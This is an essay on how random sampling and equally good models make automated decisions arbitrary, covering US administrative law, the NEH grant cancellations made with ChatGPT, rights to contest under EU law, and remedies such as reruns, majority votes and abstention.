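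Kagan accepted that the Board might have good reasons for limiting the waiver, but said it had to do so rationally. If the Board flipped a coin to decide who could apply, she wrote, "we would reverse the policy in an instant". An agency has to consider relevant factors, which here meant factors at least loosely connected to the purposes of immigration law or the proper running of the immigration system. Comparing the two lists was as irrelevant to whether Judulang should stay as flipping a coin.

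The government replied that the Board had long followed this approach and that it saved money. Kagan doubted both claims, because the Board had repeatedly changed its method and officials already did similar work when people sought entry. She also thought that neither claim would be enough even if true. Deciding by coin flip would be arbitrary no matter how long an agency had done it. Agencies may consider costs, but if low cost could justify an arbitrary policy, it could also justify flipping coins.

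Kagan also found chance in how officials chose their charges. The same conviction could fall under several deportation grounds, only one of which had a match on the other list. Someone who arrived in 1984 and committed manslaughter in 1988 could face a charge that allowed a waiver or one that ruled it out. The government gave no reason to think that officials chose systematically. Of two people in identical situations, one might therefore be deported while the other gained the right to stay, depending on which official each met. She quoted Judge Learned Hand's earlier warning that deportation must not become a "sport of chance".

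The Court sent Judulang's case back without deciding that he should get a waiver, or even that he must be allowed to apply for one. The Board could still limit eligibility in another way, even an equally cheap one, as long as it was rational.

### Whether a sampled decision is like the coin

Suppose an immigration office decides each residence permit application by running a language model once. In a close case, the random number the decoder generates can determine the result, even though it has nothing to do with whether the person should stay.

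Suppose the office measured each applicant's probability of a favourable output and then spun a wheel. An applicant with a probability of 0.7 would get a permit if the wheel stopped on the 70 per cent of it painted green. Everyone would have the same chance as with a single run of the model. A court that followed Kagan would probably reject the wheel, at least if there were enough permits for everyone who qualified, and it is hard to see why the office should be allowed to do the same thing with software.

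The office could reply that the model's output, unlike Kagan's coin, depends on the application. The model approves nearly all of the strongest applications and refuses nearly all of the weakest, so the policy as a whole is far more than loosely connected to the purposes of immigration law. The irrelevant comparison in Judulang's case controlled who could apply for a waiver, whereas the draw matters only in close cases. Every procedure produces some mistakes, and courts do not strike down a policy simply because they can think of a better one.

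This is a reasonable defence of using the model, but the office also needs a reason for settling close cases with a single draw. The Supreme Court described what counts as a reason in Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm (1983). The government had cancelled a rule that required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. It argued that the belts, which most manufacturers planned to use, would save few lives because drivers could detach them. The Court found the cancellation arbitrary, partly because the government had not considered simply requiring airbags.

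Under State Farm, an agency must look at the relevant data and explain how they led to its decision. Its action is arbitrary if, among other things, it ignored an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. An office that never checked whether its model gives the same answer twice would be vulnerable on the first ground. An office that did check would have to explain why it still ran each file only once, and after Judulang it could not rely on cost alone. It might have a good answer if, for example, it had found very few close cases and sent all of them to an official. A court would probably care less about whether the system involves chance than about whether the office knew of it and had a reason to accept it.

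An office that uses one fixed model is in a stronger position because the model is a consistent rule connected to the office's purposes, even if a random seed determined which model it got. Agencies often have to draw a line that could reasonably have gone somewhere else. The office would still have to explain how it chose the model, and the written record that Black and colleagues recommend would help.

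A court might not notice that a random draw decided the outcome. Judges usually review the reasons an agency gave at the time, and a language model can write plausible reasons for either result, as the study of legal questions showed. A refusal that cites a short employment history looks rational unless someone runs the same file again and gets an approval that cites savings.

### More than 1,400 grants and a one-line prompt

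In April 2025 the US government relied heavily on a language model in deciding to cancel more than 1,400 grants to scholars, writers and institutions. The grants, awarded by the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, were worth over $100 million. On 7 May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that the cancellations were unlawful.

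Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body set up to cut spending, controlled the process. Neither had any experience in government or in assessing work in the humanities. The agency's staff had already rated grants by how closely they related to "diversity, equity, and inclusion", which the president had ordered agencies to stop funding. One of the DOGE employees, Justin Fox, then used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked as unrelated.

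Fox gave ChatGPT a short description of each project and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" Fox told it to begin with yes or no and explain briefly, in under 120 characters total. Fox did not define DEI and admitted not knowing how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither employee read the grant applications.

ChatGPT answered yes for a museum exhibit about whaling, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, an edition of ancient Roman laws, and the preservation of old Boston Pops orchestra recordings. It also answered yes for a discussion series on Chinese American veterans, but no for a programme for veterans in West Texas. Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations into the spreadsheets used to select grants for cancellation. McMahon counted 1,057 grants that DOGE had identified as related to DEI and cancelled for that reason alone.

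She found no evidence of meaningful review of ChatGPT's answers. The government couldn't name any grant that Fox had kept because an answer seemed wrong. The agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations, but he noticed that some made no sense and asked DOGE to spare those grants. DOGE refused, then sent out the cancellation letters with McDonald's name at the bottom.

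It would be easy to read this as a ruling that careless use of a language model is arbitrary, but McMahon did not decide that. She gave three grounds for her decision:

1. **Freedom of speech.** The government cancelled grants because it associated them with a viewpoint it disliked, or with the previous administration.
2. **Equal protection.** It used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to select grants for cancellation.
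3. **Lack of authority.** Congress had given DOGE no power to cancel the agency's grants.

The plaintiffs had also argued that the cancellations were arbitrary and capricious under the Administrative Procedure Act. McMahon left that claim undecided because recent Supreme Court orders had made it uncertain whether her court could hear such claims about grants, and because winning it would have given the plaintiffs nothing more. In a July 2025 ruling, she had found the claim likely to succeed, but only to the extent that it rested on the free speech violation. The final ruling uses the word "arbitrary" in discussing DOGE's authority and equal protection, but not to assess the reliability of ChatGPT.

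McMahon also did not consider whether ChatGPT would have given the same answers if sampled again. Some might well have changed, since "relate at all" and an undefined term left much open to interpretation. But the decisions would have been unlawful on all three grounds even if the model had been perfectly consistent.

The government suggested that ChatGPT, and not the government, was responsible for any discrimination. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers. She wrote that when the government uses a model's classifications in an official decision, they become the government's own for constitutional purposes. Her reasoning could also apply to decisions that depend on a draw. Under it, an office that refused someone because of an unlucky draw could not blame the model, because the office chose to use the model and to run it only once.

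The case also shows how much evidence a court may need. The government at first produced only 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. In December 2025, McMahon ruled that this was not the full record. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, including material on how DOGE had selected the grants. To find out whether a random draw had decided a case, a court would also need the model's exact version and settings, and either a record of several runs or the means to repeat them, none of which an office would have if it kept only the final answer.

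McMahon also allowed the grant holders to sue as a group. The government objected that she would have to examine each grant separately to see whether it really related to DEI. She replied that this didn't matter, because the government had used the same unlawful process on all of them. People refused by a sampled system could make a similar argument. Each would find it hard to prove that another run would have gone the other way, but they all went through the same procedure and could measure its variance together.

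The government appealed the decision on 6 July 2026, and the case was still open in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, which covers one of the two lawsuits that McMahon decided together.

### The luck of getting one judge and not another

Many courts themselves use chance to assign cases to judges, partly so that nobody can steer a case to a sympathetic judge. This is the benefit Stone sees in lotteries. But judges differ, so the assignment can affect who wins.

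*Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study by the legal scholars Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, compared how often different officials granted asylum to people from the same country. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted 5 per cent of Colombians' applications and another granted 88 per cent. If the two judges received similar cases, they would have disagreed about at least 83 per cent of them.

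These figures are old, and most pairs of judges would have disagreed less, because these two were at opposite extremes. Even so, the gap is much larger than in the résumé experiments described earlier, where two runs of the same system disagreed about fewer than 10 per cent of borderline applicants. An office that replaced its officials with a language model might reduce the role of chance, even if the model sometimes changed its answer.

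An office that uses a language model to make decisions can't justify relying on a single sampled output by pointing out that courts tolerate differences between judges. Courts tolerate these differences largely because they have no choice. One judge cannot hear every case, and having ten judges hear each one would be far too expensive. Each judge is also supposed to decide on the evidence and give reasons, and a higher court can correct some of the mistakes. The office, by contrast, can have the model read the same file ten times at little cost.

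Kagan's opinion also suggests limits to what courts will accept. She objected that people with identical cases could be treated differently depending on which official chose the charge. That official was not deciding whether they deserved to stay, and apparently wasn't thinking about the waiver. A judge who grants few asylum applications is at least trying to decide whether each applicant should get asylum.

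### Judges who toss coins

Courts may assign judges by lot, but a judge who decides a case that way is likely to face serious discipline. In the early 1980s Alan Friess, a judge in New York, let a coin toss determine whether a man would spend 20 or 30 days in jail. He was later barred from judicial office. In 2007 Virginia's highest court removed a judge, James Michael Shull, partly for tossing a coin to decide which parent would have a child over a holiday.

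Friess could presumably have chosen either sentence without objection, and a coin is at least free of prejudice. Legal scholar Adam Samaha's 2009 article *Randomization in Adjudication* discusses this puzzle. If judges are known to differ, assigning cases to them at random partly randomises the results, so this accepted practice is closer than it looks to the forbidden one of deciding by coin flip.

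Random assignment still differs from a coin flip, because somebody then has to consider the evidence and take responsibility for the result. Friess owed the man he sentenced a judgement about how long he should spend in jail, but flipped a coin instead. A language model that writes out its reasoning is somewhere in between. Unlike the coin, it takes the file into account, but in a close case it would also have produced reasons for the opposite result, and nobody compared the two sets of reasons.

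Legislators sometimes order officials to draw lots. In January 2018, Virginia settled a tied House of Delegates election by drawing a name from a bowl, as state law required. The United States has also used lotteries for military service and visas. In their 2015 article *May the Odds Be Ever in Your Favor*, Ronen Perry and Tal Zarsky treat such lotteries as a way of distributing benefits and burdens. In each example, the lottery was public and not everyone could be chosen, unlike in a decision about whether one person meets the criteria for a benefit.

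When the evidence in a court case is evenly balanced, the side with the burden of proof loses. This rule can be harsh, but everyone knows it beforehand and it works the same way each time. An agency could treat Tom's case similarly. Since he already receives the benefit, it could require clear evidence before stopping his payments, and continue them whenever repeated runs of the model disagree.

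## What can be contested when the deciding factor was chance

If the courts won't help Joan, she can still ask the bank to reconsider. Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it reconsidered on its merits. Most complaints start from a mistake, such as an old debt that the applicant has already paid, but Joan's file contains none, and the reasons in her refusal letter may all be true. The deciding factor was a random number at the first bank and a developer's choice of model at the second, neither of which a refusal letter would normally mention.

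### Why an explanation is not enough

*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analyses responses from people and organisations to Australia's proposed AI ethics framework. Many respondents saw an explanation as a necessary step, because without one a person can't tell whether there is anything to contest. But the person also needs a way to have somebody review the decision. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) argues that explaining how a model reached its decision doesn't show whether the decision followed the relevant rules.

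In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) define contestability narrowly, as giving people information they can use to demand that an institution revoke its decision. They distinguish it from justification, which concerns whether the institution should use the model at all, and from recourse, which is help in getting a better decision next time. If the bank tells Joan to apply again after six months in her job, it is offering her recourse on the assumption that the refusal was right.

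Huang and Grote also distinguish two standards of evidence. Evidence meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious enough possibility of error that someone should review the case. It meets the overturning standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. They require only the first. Joan could probably meet it by showing that her refusal depended on chance, but the same evidence may not be enough to get her the loan.

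### The facts, the rule, the model and the draw

Facts are the easiest thing to challenge. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has the wrong figure for her debts relative to her income. The bank should show her the record, correct it and run the application again. With a sampled system, however, the new result is hard to interpret. If Aisha's probability of approval was 0.7 both before and after the correction, the rerun would probably approve her, and people would credit the correction. If the correction raised it from 0.3 to 0.9, she would still have a one in ten chance of a second refusal, and might conclude that the error hadn't mattered.

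Joan could also add facts. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue that evidence the model never received can be a good reason to overturn its decision, even if the model handled the original file perfectly. One example might be a letter from Joan's employer confirming that her job is permanent. Freiesleben et al. prove that, on average, an ideal model makes no more mistakes with extra evidence than without it.

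If Joan thinks that four months in a job shouldn't count against anybody, she is challenging the rule. Huang and Grote would call this a matter of justification, because it concerns how the bank treats all its customers. Freiesleben and colleagues leave such disputes aside too, because they hold lenders to the lenders' own principles.

They do think that Joan can challenge the choice of model. They assume that, for any file and any level of risk the bank accepts, there is one correct decision: to approve if the true probability of repayment, given the file, is above the bank's threshold. Equally good models that disagree can't all be right. If a share *p* of them would approve, the chance that a randomly chosen one is wrong is therefore at least

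min(*p*, 1 − *p*).

Thirty per cent of the models refuse Joan and the other 70 per cent approve her, so at least 30 per cent are wrong about her, and 70 per cent are if refusal is the correct decision. Freiesleben and colleagues think this kind of evidence can justify a reversal, unless the lender has a good reason to think its own model is better than the rest.

That seems too generous. The figure would also be 0.3 for an applicant whom only 30 per cent of the models would approve, and refusal is the majority answer for that person. So the formula shows that an error is a serious possibility, but not which answer is wrong. Joan must also claim that the majority of the models is more likely to be right than the minority. This is plausible, but models can make the same mistakes, as they did in the Swiss data, and the formula gives zero even if every model is wrong about her.

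Freiesleben and colleagues want the comparison models drawn at random from the same development process, without regard to the applicant's file. This addresses the objection that a developer could always build an accurate model with a special exception for one person.

The same reasoning applies to the draw. Joan's file and the bank's rules stay the same between runs, so if there is one correct decision, at least 30 per cent of the runs get it wrong. But the rules may leave open how much four months in a job should count. In that case there may be no correct decision, and Joan's complaint would be that the bank never settled the question.

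### Reasons that would have fitted either answer

The first bank's model writes out its reasoning, and a refusal letter would probably summarise it. In the example at the start, the model opens its reasoning with Joan's new job in 40 out of 100 runs and refuses her in 24 of those. It refuses her in only 6 of the other 60, so four out of five refusal letters would be about her job. Yet 16 of the 70 approvals also open with her job, and all 100 runs use the same file. Her short time in the job may explain why her favourable probability is 0.7 and not 0.95, but it can't explain why this run refused her when most would not have.

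Joan will probably believe the letter. She might wait two months before reapplying, when applying again the next morning would have given her a 70 per cent chance of approval. If she contests the refusal, she will argue about her job, and the reviewer will check the reasoning about it. The reviewer may find nothing wrong, like the legal expert who read a model's opposite answers.

The second bank has a related problem. Ganesh and colleagues point out that equally good models can produce different explanations and suggested changes, as well as different decisions. One model might refuse Joan mainly because of her job and another because of the size of the loan, so the advice she gets also depends on which model the developer happened to pick.

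Lenders often explain a model's decision with a counterfactual, which describes a small change to the applicant's file that would have reversed the decision. For example, a lender might tell an applicant, "With two more months in your job, you would have got the loan." When the decision was a single draw in a close case, running the model again on the same file could have reversed it.

Even when a model always gives the same answer for the same file, such explanations are weak grounds for an appeal. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of an explanation suggesting that an applicant would have a better chance if they asked for a larger loan. This may well be an error, but they prove that it shows only that the model's estimates are wrong for some similar file. The decision about this applicant could still be correct.

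Huang and Grote would let people put a limited number of their own "what if" questions to the model, with help from a case worker. Someone who suspected discrimination could ask whether a white applicant would have received a different result. If a sampled model ignores race and refuses a man who had a 0.7 probability of approval, he still has a 70 per cent chance of being approved when he changes only his race and tries once more. That approval would look like proof of discrimination. Huang and Grote say that the dependence on race must be robust enough to justify a review. He would need about 60 runs of each version to distinguish an approval probability of 0.7 from one of 0.9 with reasonable confidence, but Huang and Grote want to limit the number of questions because too many could reveal private data or allow someone to reconstruct the model.

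### What the law lets a refused person find out

None of the main laws on automated decisions clearly entitles Joan to learn that an equally good model would have approved her.

In the United States, the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires the reasons lenders give to describe factors they actually considered. "Length of employment" is on the regulation's sample form, so either bank, if it were American, could tick that box and comply. The Act doesn't give applicants a right of appeal. It also doesn't cover conflicting models, because a model the lender never used is not a factor it considered. A lawyer could argue that the random draw was the principal reason in a close case, but a random number is hardly a factor in the usual sense.

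The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) goes further. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. When a lender is allowed to make such a decision, the applicant generally has the right to have a person intervene, to give their point of view and to contest the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 broadly in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, which had supplied only a score to a bank that then refused a loan. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. An agency can therefore be subject to Article 22 even when someone else makes the final decision. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the ruling did not settle how much people may find out about the logic behind a score.

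In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. An Austrian court had found that Dun & Bradstreet, which produced the assessment, had not properly explained its logic. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had to describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied". A complicated formula would not be enough, but it could be appropriate to tell the customer how the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

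If the first bank were in the EU, this ruling might help Joan, because the procedure the bank actually applied was to run a language model once and accept the answer. The ruling is less helpful against the second bank, which actually applied only one model. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR should still cover the equally good models it didn't use. They say people can't understand a decision without knowing how uncertain it was, and that disagreement between equally good models measures that uncertainty. They also cite the regulation's preamble, under which institutions should minimise the risk of errors. This is a reasonable argument about what the right to contest needs to be useful, but neither ruling goes that far, and a preamble doesn't create rights by itself.

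Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It applies when an institution bases a decision on a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes many systems for credit scoring, hiring and immigration. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of a system's output. A full account of the system's role at the first bank would presumably mention that the bank relied on one sampled output. But Article 86 doesn't mention alternative models or give people a right to appeal.

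It is unclear whether this right already applies. The AI Act began to apply generally on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect a few days earlier postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The official text on EUR-Lex postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The law firm Steptoe says in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that obligations the amendments don't address keep their original dates. On a literal reading, Article 86 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026.

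But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. A bank could argue that Article 86 has no high-risk systems to cover until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use when the rules start to apply, unless the design later changes significantly. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make such systems comply, so an immigration office with an old system might refuse to explain its decisions until then.

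### Appeal by rerun

A bank could offer a very cheap appeal by running the model once more for anyone it refuses, and approving them if the second run is favourable. An applicant with a favourable probability of *p* would then get the loan with probability

*p* + (1 − *p*)*p* = 1 − (1 − *p*)².

The appeal raises the chance of a favourable decision from 70 to 91 per cent for Joan and from 30 to 51 per cent for Martin. Both gain 21 percentage points, although the model usually decides in Joan's favour and against Martin. If *p* is the chance of a favourable decision without an appeal, the gain is *p*(1 − *p*). This is half the disagreement rate, so it depends only on how close *p* is to 0.5.

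With more appeals, weak applications catch up:

| Favourable probability | One run | One appeal | Two appeals | Four appeals | Nine appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.0% | 4.0% | 5.9% | 9.6% | 18.3% |
| 0.10 | 10.0% | 19.0% | 27.1% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| 0.30 | 30.0% | 51.0% | 65.7% | 83.2% | 97.2% |
| 0.70 | 70.0% | 91.0% | 97.3% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

If Martin is prepared to appeal up to three times, he has a 76 per cent chance of a loan, which is higher than Joan's chance if she accepts her first refusal. Appeals by rerun favour persistent applicants, and people with more time, more confidence or a helpful adviser tend to be more persistent.

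Appeals that rerun the model also loosen the bank's standards without anyone deciding to. Suppose 1,000 people like Joan and 1,000 like Martin apply. With one run each, the bank makes about 1,000 loans. If everyone it refuses appeals once, it makes about 1,420. A bank that couldn't afford the extra loans would have to tighten its rules, which would make people who never appeal less likely to get a loan.

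Huang and Grote count a rerun among the remedies a person might demand. A rerun makes sense for Aisha because the bank has corrected her file. When the file hasn't changed, a rerun is just another draw, and nobody reconsiders the case on its merits. The second bank would have to try another equally good model instead, and if it chose that model at random, the arithmetic would be the same as for the first bank.

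An appeal decided by the majority of eleven new runs would separate Joan from Martin much better, raising her overall chance of approval to about 98 per cent and his to only 35 per cent. Most of Martin's 35 per cent comes from the initial run, because people don't appeal against approvals.

A rerun can also serve as evidence. Ten runs of Joan's file have a 97 per cent chance of producing at least one approval and at least one refusal. A mixed result would show a serious possibility of error. That is enough to meet Huang and Grote's triggering standard, and somebody at the bank could then read the file.

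### Whether a human reviewer would be swayed

Human review helps only if the reviewer doesn't simply repeat the model's decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at a highly selective American university that tested how much experienced staff depend on a model's output.

The university had stopped requiring standardised test scores during the Covid-19 pandemic and was receiving more applications. To help its staff, the researchers built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission and converted it to a score from 1 to 10. The models used the same features and method, but one was trained on one year of admissions data and the other on two. They ranked applicants about equally well, yet they gave different scores to 73.2 per cent of the 19,545 applicants in the experiment. For each applicant, admissions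 staff saw the score from one randomly chosen model and didn't know which model it was.

The models disagreed about 14,305 applicants. The university admitted about 4.4 per cent of these when staff saw the higher score and about 4.0 per cent when they saw the lower one. Lee and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33. The 95 per cent confidence interval is therefore

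0.42 ± 1.96 × 0.33, or from −0.23 to 1.07 percentage points.

The experiment is thus consistent with no effect, and Lee and colleagues conclude that it made little difference which score staff saw. But the study can't rule out an effect that an applicant would care about, even though it rules out a large one in percentage points. Because the university admits so few people, an increase of 1.07 points would improve an applicant's chance by more than a quarter, from 4.0 to about 5.0 per cent. Across the 14,305 applicants, it would amount to about 150 places.

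The effect also did not grow steadily with the gap between the two scores. When the first model's score was exactly three points higher, the university admitted 5.3 per cent of applicants if staff saw the higher score and 1.6 per cent if they saw the lower one. When the gap was five points, applicants whose lower score was shown were admitted more often, whichever model gave the higher score. Some of these groups were small, and with so many comparisons a few large differences are likely to arise by chance. Among applicants who got a 9 or 10 from at least one model, the estimated effect was slightly below zero.

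The experiment shows only that the staff were not strongly swayed by which of two defensible scores they saw. They may have paid little attention to the scores, or they may have taken them seriously but ignored modest differences. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, and it doesn't show that the staff would notice a mistake by the model.

The result will probably be different when people review automated refusals. The university used the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved early attention, and no score admitted or rejected anyone by itself. Staff also read essays and recommendation letters, and the models did not have the letters. At Joan's bank, the output is the decision, so if two runs give opposite answers, the choice between them changes her chance of a loan by 100 percentage points, not by 0.42. A reviewer on appeal would start with a refusal and a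 fluent argument for it, and might have nothing else to read except the file the model used.

Lee and colleagues cite other research with mixed findings on how well people correct models. Staff on a child welfare hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. In an experiment, people monitoring a model were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. Judges in Virginia gave longer sentences to defendants with higher risk scores, but were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores.

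A bank could put its reviewers in a position more like that of the admissions staff by letting them read Joan's file, and anything she wants to add, before they see the model's answer. Any model reasoning they see should include an argument from a run that approved her and one from a run that refused her.

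## Reducing the variance, and what that costs

Joan can ask for a review only after the bank has refused her. The bank could also make its answers less variable before it sends any letters, for example by using the most common answer from several runs or by having a person decide the files on which the runs disagree. Developers of scoring models can use the disagreement between two models to correct them, or choose between them for a stated reason. Some of the drawbacks affect the institution and others affect applicants.

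### Taking a vote

If the first bank runs Joan's file five times and follows the majority, it approves her when at least three runs do. The probability of this is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

Two such votes would disagree about 27 per cent of the time (2 × 0.84 × 0.16), compared with 42 per cent for two single runs. For other applicants, the effect depends on how strongly the model leans, and which way:

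| Favourable probability | One run | Five runs | Eleven runs | 101 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 30% | 16% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.55 | 55% | 59% | 63% | 84% |
| 0.70 | 70% | 84% | 92% | over 99.9% |

Voting helps least in the closest cases. An applicant whom each run favours with probability 0.55 needs 101 runs to be as likely to get a loan as Joan is with five, and at exactly 0.5 the result is a coin flip however many runs are used.

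It also makes things worse for people like Martin, whose chance falls from 30 to 16 per cent. If 1,000 people like him applied, the bank would make about 163 loans instead of 300, even with the same lending rules. An employer whose borderline applicants mostly lean towards rejection would see the same drop. The bank could require only two favourable runs out of five, which would give Martin a 47 per cent chance and Joan 97 per cent, but somebody would have to justify choosing two.

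All five runs use the same wording and the same order of permitted answers, so taking a vote doesn't reduce the effect of either. Priest tried rewriting every file in one standard style, but this did not clearly help. A bank could vary the wording and the order from run to run, so that the vote averages over them too.

The second bank could let several of its equally good models vote. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* tested this with 25 models on each of four prediction tasks: income, reoffending, moving house and long commutes. A majority vote changed accuracy by less than 1 per cent in either direction compared with averaging the models' probabilities. Drawing one model at random for each person lowered accuracy by 1 to 4 per cent.

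The quality of a vote depends on the quality of the models voting. In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) gradually replaced the models in a voting pool with random guessers, and two or three were enough to make the vote much worse.

### Declining to decide

A vote of three to two produces an answer that looks as definite as one of five to none. Cooper, Lee and colleagues, in *Is My Prediction Arbitrary?*, developed an ensemble, a group of models whose answers a program combines, that gives no answer when the answer would be arbitrary. This is called abstention, and the strictest version requires all the models or runs to agree. With *k* runs, the chance of getting any answer is

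*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If five runs all had to agree, Joan would get an answer only 17 per cent of the time, and her file would otherwise go to a person. Two sets of five runs would give her opposite unanimous answers less than one time in a thousand.

But chance influences who gets a human decision. An applicant with a 0.9 probability of a favourable output on each run has a 41 per cent chance of going to a reviewer instead of getting an automatic answer. Larger ensembles also send some fairly clear cases to reviewers. With ten runs, an applicant with a probability of 0.98 would have an 18 per cent chance of review.

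In the earlier example of 10,000 applicants, 1,000 had even odds and the others always got the same answer. If the bank required five runs to agree before it accepted an answer, it would have to review about 938 files by hand, and the other 62 or so of the 1,000 would still get an answer that depended on luck.

### Abstention in medical imaging

The largest test of unanimous ensembles among the studies discussed here comes from medicine. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,000 models to classify blood cells, abdominal CT scans, eye scans, chest X-rays and breast ultrasounds. For each type of image, they trained four neural network designs 50 times each, changing only the random starting values of the last layer between runs. The training sets ranged from 546 ultrasounds to 223,414 X-rays.

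In 998 of the 1,000 cases, a conservative statistical test could not distinguish a model's accuracy from that of the best copy of the same design. This is partly because the test sets were small, with only 156 ultrasounds. A second test, which compared the models image by image, distinguished many more of them. For one design on CT scans, it distinguished all but 12 per cent of the other copies from the best, so "equally valid" is a generous description of some of these models.

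The share of images on which at least one copy dissented ranged from 1.2 per cent for blood cells with one design to 50 per cent for ultrasounds with another. Lockfisch and colleagues then formed ensembles of two, five and ten models that gave an answer only if all their members agreed, and checked how often a second ensemble of the same size gave the same answer. For the ResNet50 design, the results were:

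| Images | Agreement between two single models | Agreement between two ensembles of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Abdominal CT | 95.9% | 97.5% |
| Eye scans | 94.6% | 96.2% |
| Chest X-rays | 96.7% | 97.8% |
| Breast ultrasound | 90.0% | 87.9% |

The ensemble figures cover only images on which the first ensemble gave an answer. They are conservative, because an image on which the second ensemble abstained does not count as agreement. Larger ensembles abstain more often, which may be why agreement fell for ultrasounds with two of the four designs.

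When the ensembles gave an answer, it was correct more often than a single model's answer. However, larger ensembles gave answers for fewer images.

Abstention cannot catch an error that all the models share. The best ResNet50 model got 16.8 per cent of the X-ray labels wrong, but two such models disagreed on only 3.3 per cent. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong, so disagreements account for less than two percentage points of each model's error. The two models must have shared about nine-tenths of their errors, and the models in an ensemble would tend to make these errors unanimously.

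A better model can also reduce disagreement without abstention. Lockfisch and colleagues trained another 500 models to compare a small network with one nearly four times its size. On eye scans, the larger network raised accuracy from 86.7 to 91.1 per cent, and the share of images on which all 50 copies agreed rose by 9.9 percentage points. On X-rays, neither figure changed much, but 5.2 per cent of the images switched between unanimous and disputed. A hospital that upgraded its model could therefore introduce disagreement on some previously unanimous images without noticing any change in the averages.

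### Who decides the disputed cases

The medical study did not test whether doctors would do better on the images the ensembles left to them. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, point out that abstention assumes people judge uncertain cases better without the model, which is often doubtful. Neither a loan officer nor the model can observe in advance whether Joan will repay. The officer's main advantage is being able to ask for more evidence, such as a letter from her employer. If the bank has no officers to spare, an abstention may become a refusal, as Meyer and colleagues warned.

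Abstention may also affect some groups more than others. Suppose 900 of a bank's applicants belong to a group that is common in the system's training data and 100 to a group that is rare in it, and the system abstains on 5 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second. Reviewers then get 45 files from the larger group and 20 from the smaller one, so the smaller group makes up a tenth of the applicants but almost a third of the reviews. On average, its members wait longer, and their results depend more on which officer they get.

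Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could be unlawful discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010, even though the abstention threshold is the same for every group. Their lending case is hypothetical, and in the random forest experiments described earlier, self-consistency rarely differed much between groups. A bank would have to measure its own abstention rates by group to know whether it had this problem.

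*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) showed that abstention can widen the gaps in accuracy between groups even when it raises average accuracy. In *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, Schreuder and Chzhen (2021) developed a correction that limits both unfairness and abstention. It works on any model that produces scores and needs only extra cases, whose outcomes need not be known. But it can't improve the human reviews of cases on which the model abstains.

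Sargeant and colleagues prefer "selective friction", in which the reviewer always sees the model's prediction, with a yellow flag if the prediction is uncertain. They think this is legally safer because nobody loses access to the prediction, but they admit it may not improve decisions. People often follow a model too readily, and many find information about uncertainty hard to interpret.

### Two models that correct each other

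The Reconcile procedure in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) uses the disagreement between models to improve them, whereas voting and abstention leave them unchanged. It starts with two models that predict probabilities, plus a set of cases with known outcomes that neither model saw in training.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 such cases, and models A and B are about equally accurate:

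1. **Find the disagreements.** The bank lists everyone for whom the two predictions differ by more than a chosen margin, say 10 percentage points. There are 200 such people.
2. **Split them by direction.** A gives the higher probability of repayment to 120 of them and B to the other 80.
3. **Compare with what happened.** For the 120, A's predictions average 80 per cent and B's 60 per cent. In fact, 75 of them repaid, or 62.5 per cent.
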